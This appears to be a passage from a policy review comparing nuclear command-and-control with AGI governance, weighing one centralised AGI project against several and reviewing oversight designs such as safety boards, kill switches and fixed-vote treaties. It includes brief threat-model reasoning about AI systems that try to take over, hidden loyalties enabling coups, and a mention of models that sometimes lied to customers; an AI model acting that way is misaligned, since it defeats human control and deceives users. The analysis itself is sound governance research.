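Arms control between the two largest nuclear powers has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. China was never a party and is expanding its arsenal, so an agreement between only the United States and Russia would no longer cover all the main competitors.

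### Who may order a launch

The number of people who could start a nuclear war differs from the number of states with nuclear weapons. Each state must ensure that its weapons always work when its leaders order an attack and are never used when they do not. Sanaei takes this "always/never dilemma" from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Under assertive control, political leaders must approve any use, while under delegative control, military commanders may act without them in some circumstances.

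In the United States only the president can authorise a nuclear attack, and the law does not require anyone else to agree. This prevents a general from lawfully starting a war, but it leaves nobody with a veto if the president is mistaken, unwell or reckless. It also gives an enemy a reason to kill the president first. The British prime minister guards against a similar attack by writing sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government is destroyed. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency.

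To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each person with authority to order an attack has a 0.1% chance of wrongly doing so during a crisis, and a surprise strike has a 30% chance of killing or cutting off each of them.

| Who can order an attack | Chance of a wrongful order | Chance that nobody can order retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 0.1% | 30% |
| Any one of five people | 0.5% | 0.2% |
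| Two leaders, who must agree | 0.0001% | 51% |
| Any two of five people | 0.001% | 3% |

Letting any two of five people act together makes both a wrongful order and a failure to give a justified one less likely than relying on one leader. This advantage depends on the five making mistakes independently. If a twentieth of each person's risk of error came from a false warning that would deceive all five, a wrongful order would be about six times more likely than if their mistakes were independent. Two people also need time to confer, and a missile from a nearby submarine might leave only minutes. States could reduce that pressure by making their weapons hard to destroy, so that nobody has to decide before the first explosion.

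Formal authority over nuclear weapons matters little if the people holding them can use them without it. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and one officer later said the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, reportedly helped calm him. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

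Keeping the parts of a weapon separate gives stronger control than an order does. Sanaei notes that until the Korean War, a civilian agency kept the nuclear material for American bombs, and the armed forces had only the other parts. Many later weapons have electronic locks that require a code. These measures make unauthorised use harder, but they can also delay an authorised launch, or prevent it if the people with the codes are dead.

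### The limits of the analogy

Nuclear weapons have been unusually easy to restrict because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If ordinary materials had been enough, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, inspectors could not have monitored them all. Every known holder has been a state, with territory and leaders that an enemy can threaten. The record is therefore weak evidence that deterrence would restrain thousands of private groups with an engineered virus.

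Nuclear programmes are also comparatively visible because they need mines, large plants and, usually, tests. By contrast, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. Barnard and colleagues had a similar problem with nuclear energy, but they could base controls on uranium.

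Zaidi and Dafoe add that states gain little from more nuclear weapons once they can reliably retaliate, but that there is no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. This gives less reason to expect AI rivals to settle into a stable balance as the nuclear powers did. Another difference is that private companies do most of the work on AI, while governments controlled early nuclear technology.

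Even for nuclear weapons, the record is short. Two or more states have had them for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the annual chance of one were 0.1%, the chance of 77 years without one would be 93%. At 1% a year it would be 46%, and at 3% about 10%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk of 5% or 10% a year, but only weak evidence that the risk is very low, because a less safe world could have had the same record with moderate luck.

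The near misses are ambiguous evidence, because each false alarm that someone caught may show that the safeguards work or that they are needed too often. Historians can study only the incidents that ended well, and if one had led to a war that killed most of humanity, fewer people would be alive to study it.

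## One advanced AI project or several

The United States built the first atomic bomb in a single government project, and some people want it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) the same way. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can do. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Merging the existing projects would affect the race between developers, the ease of seizing power and the security of the models, and it could improve one while worsening another.

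### Who builds the most advanced AI now

In late 2026, a handful of American companies lead the field, with Chinese developers behind them. By Amodei's account, the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none has a commanding lead. The supply chain is even more concentrated, because all of these companies depend on the same few makers of chips and chip-making machines.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, disputes the view that rising costs will eventually leave only one developer. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.) If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. For example, revenue of $250 billion can support two developers if each spends $100 billion on training, but only one if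 training costs $150 billion. Antitrust law also makes a monopoly less likely.

The US government has so far left development to private companies. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. More recently, PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported in June that both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had expressed interest in government stakes in AI companies. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), Sam Altman was suggesting in July that each leading company give American sovereign funds 5% of its shares.

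A 5% stake would bring the government money but little say, since the other shareholders could easily outvote it. The stake would also give the government a financial reason to go easy on the companies it regulates. Ackerman goes much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants to take it out of the hands of "oligarchs". Adam Thierer opposes this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, and points out that every big change in information technology has led to similar calls for political control.

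### Racing at home and with China

Hadshar and Davidson compare several Western AI projects with a single one, which the government would create by merging them or shutting down all but the leader. They assume that all the Western projects are in effect American. They define a single project as only one organisation doing pretraining, so several strictly regulated companies do not count as one.

No Western rival could overtake a single project, so its leaders could spend longer on safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it seems. Teams within the project might still race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without a merger. Merging the companies would also end any race to the top, in which they compete to look responsible and sell safer products.

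The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all American computing power might speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by pooling its own resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30. If a merger cuts the American time by a quarter, to 18 months, the lead grows from 6 months to 12. If China also cuts its time by a quarter, to 22.5 months, the lead is only 4.5 months, less than before the merger.

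China might also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that set up the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, no matter how long its lead.

The merger might not speed up American progress. Commenting on the version of *Should there be just one western AGI project* posted on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth argued that centralisation would slow progress a great deal. This might be an advantage, since it would leave more time to work out how to control AI. Hadshar and Davidson had treated bureaucracy mainly as a threat to the American lead, and they accepted that they had not presented the slowdown as a possible advantage. But one of them did not want to slow progress by making the project less competent, because the safety work would also need competent people.

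Commenters disagreed about how centralisation affected past research. Before the Manhattan Project hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb, so it sped up work that had barely begun and is weak evidence about merging projects already under way. Nuclear fusion may be a closer comparison. On one account, fusion research advanced quickly in the 1960s while there were many small projects, then slowed once most of the money went to a few large machines of one design. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, and that centralisation may have resulted from the difficulty rather than caused it. If a merged AI project made slow progress, the same dispute would arise over whether centralisation was the cause.

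### Power and access

A single project would hold more power than any one of several competitors. It would have more resources, and no other Western organisation would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would probably also work more closely with the government, because the president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. A merger would therefore leave fewer independent centres of power.

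A single project could also leave everyone else with worse AI. A company with competitors has to sell its best products or lose customers. A commenter objected that a monopolist would still want to sell, and could charge very high prices. The reply was that it could sell its older models at those prices and keep the newest for itself. The gap between the insiders' AI and the public's would then widen even as the public's improved, which would make an AI-enabled coup easier. Hidden loyalties would also be harder to find if nobody outside the project had the skill to look for them.

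How much a merger would add to the danger depends partly on how concentrated power would become without it. If one company was about to pull far ahead, the government would be replacing one dominant organisation with another. Hadshar and Davidson also mention that a merger could spread power more widely if it slowed the United States so much that China kept up, since neither country could then dominate the world. They give this little weight because it requires several other things to be true.

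A government could build checks into the project, such as letting many companies adapt the models and compete to sell them, or forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less dependable than competition. A company with rivals loses customers when it stops serving them, but rules restrain a monopoly only if somebody can still enforce them.

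### Security against theft

If a model's weights were stolen, terrorists might use the model to make a weapon, and China could use it to catch up. A single project has fewer systems to defend than several projects and could draw on the government's best security.

One commenter supposed that hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, but a 33% chance with each of three projects because they have to divide their effort. The chance that they steal at least one model is then 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance of breaking into each would have to fall to about 21%. The calculation assumes that a model stolen from any of the three would be as dangerous as one stolen from the single project.

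Hadshar and Davidson give two reasons why merging AI projects might not improve security. First, the merged project might have more employees than the separate projects combined. In one of their examples, three companies have 100 employees each, but the merged project has 1,000 because of heavy government funding. If each employee has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of a leak rises from 26% to 63%. Second, China might try much harder to steal from a national project, and might start sooner, before the project's security was ready.

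One commenter objected to this second point because a more capable model is always more worth stealing, whoever built it. The commenter argued that we should therefore compare one project and several at the same level of capability, where the single project would be better protected. One author replied that China would infer from the merger itself that the United States considered AGI decisive, and would try harder to steal the model even if it was no better. This seems plausible if the project's stated aim is to beat China, but less so if its stated aim is safety.

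Several projects also need only adequate security. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could provide or require strong protection for each project, and one of the pair expected it could do so for two to five projects. If so, merging them would add little security.

### More gambles

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody should be confident that merging AI projects into one would be good. They think it would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power, though they call this very uncertain. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

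The most detailed objection in the LessWrong discussion uses Bostrom's urn of inventions. Each new AGI is a draw from an urn that contains some dangerous systems, so more projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that tries to take over, five projects have a 23% chance of building at least one such AI. The commenter thought one might be enough for catastrophe, because destroying or threatening people is easier than protecting them. A single project could also inspect each system before building the next, and use the safe ones to improve its methods.

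A single good project might save everyone by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it, or by producing evidence of danger that no other company could ignore. Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of solving the problem. If one success is enough to protect the world, having five projects instead of one raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 40% to 92%. If one failure is enough to destroy the world, having five lowers that chance to 1%. Both differences would be smaller if the companies used similar methods, because their projects would tend to succeed or fail together.

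The author expected one good project to matter more for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world. The commenter doubted that the good project would share its solution, because companies guard valuable discoveries and had shared little safety research relevant to their products.

Later both became less confident that customers would reward safety, because many people had switched to more capable models that sometimes lied to them. By then the author had also become more worried about races, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. That seems sensible to us, because if a second project can check the first, a sixth adds much less oversight but is still another source of risk.

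Another commenter argued that the verdict depends on a low risk of AI takeover, because a human dictator is a danger only if humans still control the AI. If they are likely to lose control, how careful the first project is matters much more than whether it has rivals. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher. One of the two replied that a merger might not help even if the risk were much higher, because it could intensify the race with China.

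### An illustrative sum

The figures in this table are invented. The last column gives the chance of at least one of the three disasters, assuming they are independent. With several projects, for example, the chance is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.98).

| Arrangement | AI takeover | Disaster from stolen models | Seizure of power | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 10% | 3% | 2% | about 14% |
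| One project | 8% | 2% | 6% | about 15% |
| One project with better checks | 8% | 2% | 3% | about 12.5% |

Merging the projects lowers two of the three risks but slightly raises the total, because it makes a seizure of power three times as likely. If checks halved that risk, the single project would be safer. The two arrangements are equally safe when the single project's risk of a seizure of power is about 5%. If the other figures are right, a government has no good reason to merge the projects unless it can explain how it would keep the risk below that level.

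The result also depends on the risk of takeover. Suppose a merger without the better checks always cuts that risk by a fifth, as in the table. If the takeover risk with several projects is 40%, the total risk is 43% with several and 37% with one, so the merger is clearly better. If the takeover risk with several projects is only 2%, the totals are about 7% and 9%, so the merger is worse. The totals are equal when the takeover risk with several projects is about 14%. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about the merger because one puts that risk at 5% and the other at 30%.

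If China responded to the merger by racing harder, the merger might not reduce takeover risk at all. The single project's total in the table would then be 17%. The sum also counts all three disasters as equally bad. A stolen model might cause a pandemic from which humanity recovered, whereas a takeover or a lasting dictatorship would more likely be existential.

### Who would decide, and who could stop them

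Researchers have proposed several ways to organise AGI development, which differ in how many projects there would be and in who would control them.

| Design | Who decides | Who can use the best models | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Whoever that government permits | Safety board, auditors, legislature |
| Multilateral project | Member states, with 52% of votes for the US | Members, plus limited access for countries that obey the rules | Two-thirds votes, kill switches, time limit |
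| Joint research body | Member states together | Whoever the founding treaty allows | The other members |
| Open global investment | Company boards and shareholders | Customers, within the law | The company and its host government can each refuse |
| Regulated competition | Several companies, with a regulator for the largest training runs | Customers and, for slightly older models, rival companies | Competitors, regulator, courts |

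Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make a centralised US AI project safer, without taking a position on whether the country should centralise development. She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to show at each checkpoint that it was safe to continue. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and employees could raise concerns anonymously through a representative.

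The technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in efficiency, had grown by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI's policy required new tests after every twofold increase, Anthropic's after every fourfold and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would trigger six rounds of testing at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

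These checks would work only if the people responsible for them knew what was going on. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the original Manhattan Project existed. Vice President Harry Truman was unaware of it until President Roosevelt died. A secret AGI project could escape oversight in the same way, and it would have no competitor able to notice that something was wrong.

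**A multilateral project.** Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI improved so fast that the first project to reach AGI could dominate everyone else. That project's governing board would decide whom the AI obeyed, so the board might in effect become a world government. The note argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a project that several democratic governments run together under temporary rules, but it does not claim that such a project is best overall.

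The note recommends fixed votes because AGI might allow countries to create huge numbers of digital citizens. If each citizen had one vote, the country that created them fastest could take control. One vote per country would overrepresent small countries, about 100 of which would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. But fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed, which is one reason for the time limit.

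Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a draft treaty for a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, the other founders would hold 15% between them, and the rest would go to other countries and investors. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Countries outside the project would get benefits, such as a share of the profits, if they did not train the largest models without permission. The arrangement would end five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, and the members would then negotiate a permanent one.

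With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whose wishes it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If only the founders had voting shares at first, the United States would have about 78% of the votes, enough to meet the first condition alone, but it would still need at least five of the other eight founders to agree.

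The treaty would also have physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, all the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches, and nobody could decrypt the model's weights without two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards are limited because a model usually has to be decrypted while it runs, and half of the data centres would be on American soil. The kill switches could also be used by mistake. If any one of nine leaders could shut the project down, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the annual chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 9%. To address this, Bostrom suggests keeping the machines running as long as a set number of countries send regular signals of consent.

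William MacAskill admits that his draft treaty excludes most of the world's population from real influence. One argument for accepting this is that the United States would probably reject anything more equal. *AGI and World Government* adds that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters is a much larger improvement than moving from 100 million to 8 billion. That is true if we count in multiples, but it may not persuade the people left out. The note also cites a survey in which 64% of respondents across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries likely to join.

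MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, whereas Hadshar and Davidson thought a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. These views are compatible, because foreign governments with real powers could provide some of the checks that merging Western projects would remove. MacAskill still worries that his plan would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

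Other proposals call for a joint research body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which gives each member state one vote on its governing council and publishes its results. A "CERN for AGI" could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to other great powers. But publication would be dangerous if a result helped people build weapons, and Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could keep secrets. He also notes that a joint project would not stop companies or governments from running rival ones. Preventing those would require a treaty much like the one the great powers failed to agree on for nuclear energy in 1946.

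Under Bostrom's own proposal, open global investment, companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Foreign rivals would then have a share of the profits and some votes, which might make them less desperate to race. The model works with one company or several, and Bostrom does not say which is better.

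Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. The national project scores 0.96 even if all Americans have equal influence over it, while worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and owning shares may not bring control, because companies could separate votes from profits. Bostrom illustrates this with shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If founders held 1% of the shares with 1,000 votes each and everyone else's shares had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

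The main check is that either the company or the government can refuse to go ahead, whereas a national project needs only the government's consent. But a company that a government cannot take over is also harder to stop in an emergency, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can seriously harm a company without owning it. Bostrom says he is not very confident in the model and that the status quo already roughly resembles it. The resemblance has grown slightly since he wrote, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly.

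**Regulated competition.** Several companies could keep competing if a central body had to approve the training of much more capable models. To stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell rival developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. Rivals would then never be more than a factor of ten behind in effective compute, so they could still check the leader and compete with it.

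The rule increases the risk of theft, because every sale puts the weights in another building. A factor of ten might also matter much more at some stages of development than at others. And the regulator would itself become a centre of power. If it approved only the president's favourite company, the country would in effect have a single project.

Hadshar and Davidson also describe a compromise in which one project does all the pretraining and safety testing, while more than five private companies adapt its models and compete for customers. This would end the domestic race to train larger models but still leave several companies selling products. The project would be strictly banned from selling to the public, lobbying and trying to shape public opinion. However, its staff would have every new model before anyone else and would know how to adapt it for their own use, so the outside monitors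 would have to be able to see what the project did with its models before releasing them.
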